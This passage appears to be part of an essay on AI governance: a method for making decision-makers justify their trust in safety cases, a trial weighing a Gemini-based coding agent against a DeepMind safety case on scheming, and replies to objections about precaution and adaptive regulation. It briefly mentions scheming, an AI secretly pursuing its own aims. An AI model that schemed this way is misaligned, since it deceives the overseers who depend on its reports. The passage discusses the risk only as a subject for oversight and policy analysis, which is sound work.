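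The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything. They may rely on an expert for some parts, but must state why that trust is justified. They also keep a list of what they don't understand and mark whether the decision depends on each item. For example, not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something they don't understand, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

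A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary company whose robots work beside people. The company's chief executive wanted programmers to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, but it covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. Reviewers took its threshold for severe harm to be over $1 billion, while the company wanted losses below $10 million. The team narrowed the proposal to one department and added controls. It still couldn't justify using the agent, so it instead considered whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence.

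This result is useful because the method exposed a gap that a polished document might have hidden. Writing the statements also made team members admit they still didn't understand parts of a case they had helped build. But the team devised the tests for decision-makers without taking them, so there is no evidence yet that passing leads to better decisions. In a real company, a chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone would show that this chain of trust is justified.

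### Objections and replies

One objection is that the language of complexity can justify almost any policy. If small causes can have huge effects, a regulator can argue for acting at once, and a company can argue that the regulation will backfire. Paz, who builds a theory of regulation on complexity, complains that people often use the word as a mere "rhetorical label" for difficulty or uncertainty.

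The best reply is to require anyone who predicts a cascade to say which systems depend on each other, how quickly a failure would spread and what would stop it. An STPA control diagram can record the answers so that others can check them against the real system. The answers will sometimes favour lighter rules, as with a program that has no connection to anything important, and if they never did, the theory would not be guiding the decision.

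Deciding when to act on thin evidence is a harder problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a cascade costing $1 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the cascade is above one in 1,000, but early evidence may not be enough to distinguish one in 500 from one in 5,000. Caution can also do serious harm. If a regulator delays an accurate diagnosis program, patients may die of cancers the program would have found.

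Kolt and colleagues accept that the precautionary principle can fail a cost-benefit test, and would use it mainly where harm could spread fast. A regulator can also choose measures that are easy to reverse, such as a limited release with an expiry date, and use the time to gather evidence. This reduces the harm from a mistaken precaution, but not for a patient who needed the program in the meantime.

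Adaptive rules also reduce legal certainty. A company may spend two years building a product to one standard, then find that the standard has changed. Broad standards have a similar effect, because the company may learn what they require only when an official enforces them. Large developers can afford lawyers to follow the changes, so the uncertainty may hurt small developers most.

Kolt and colleagues reply that detailed rules can't anticipate every case, so a fixed rule may be predictable but address the wrong thing. Legislators can also make the process of changing rules predictable by setting regular review dates, giving notice before a new rule applies and protecting companies that followed the old one in good faith. California's law partly does this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. But notice periods delay new rules,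 so a regulator would still need emergency powers for harm that spreads within days, and companies can't plan around those powers.
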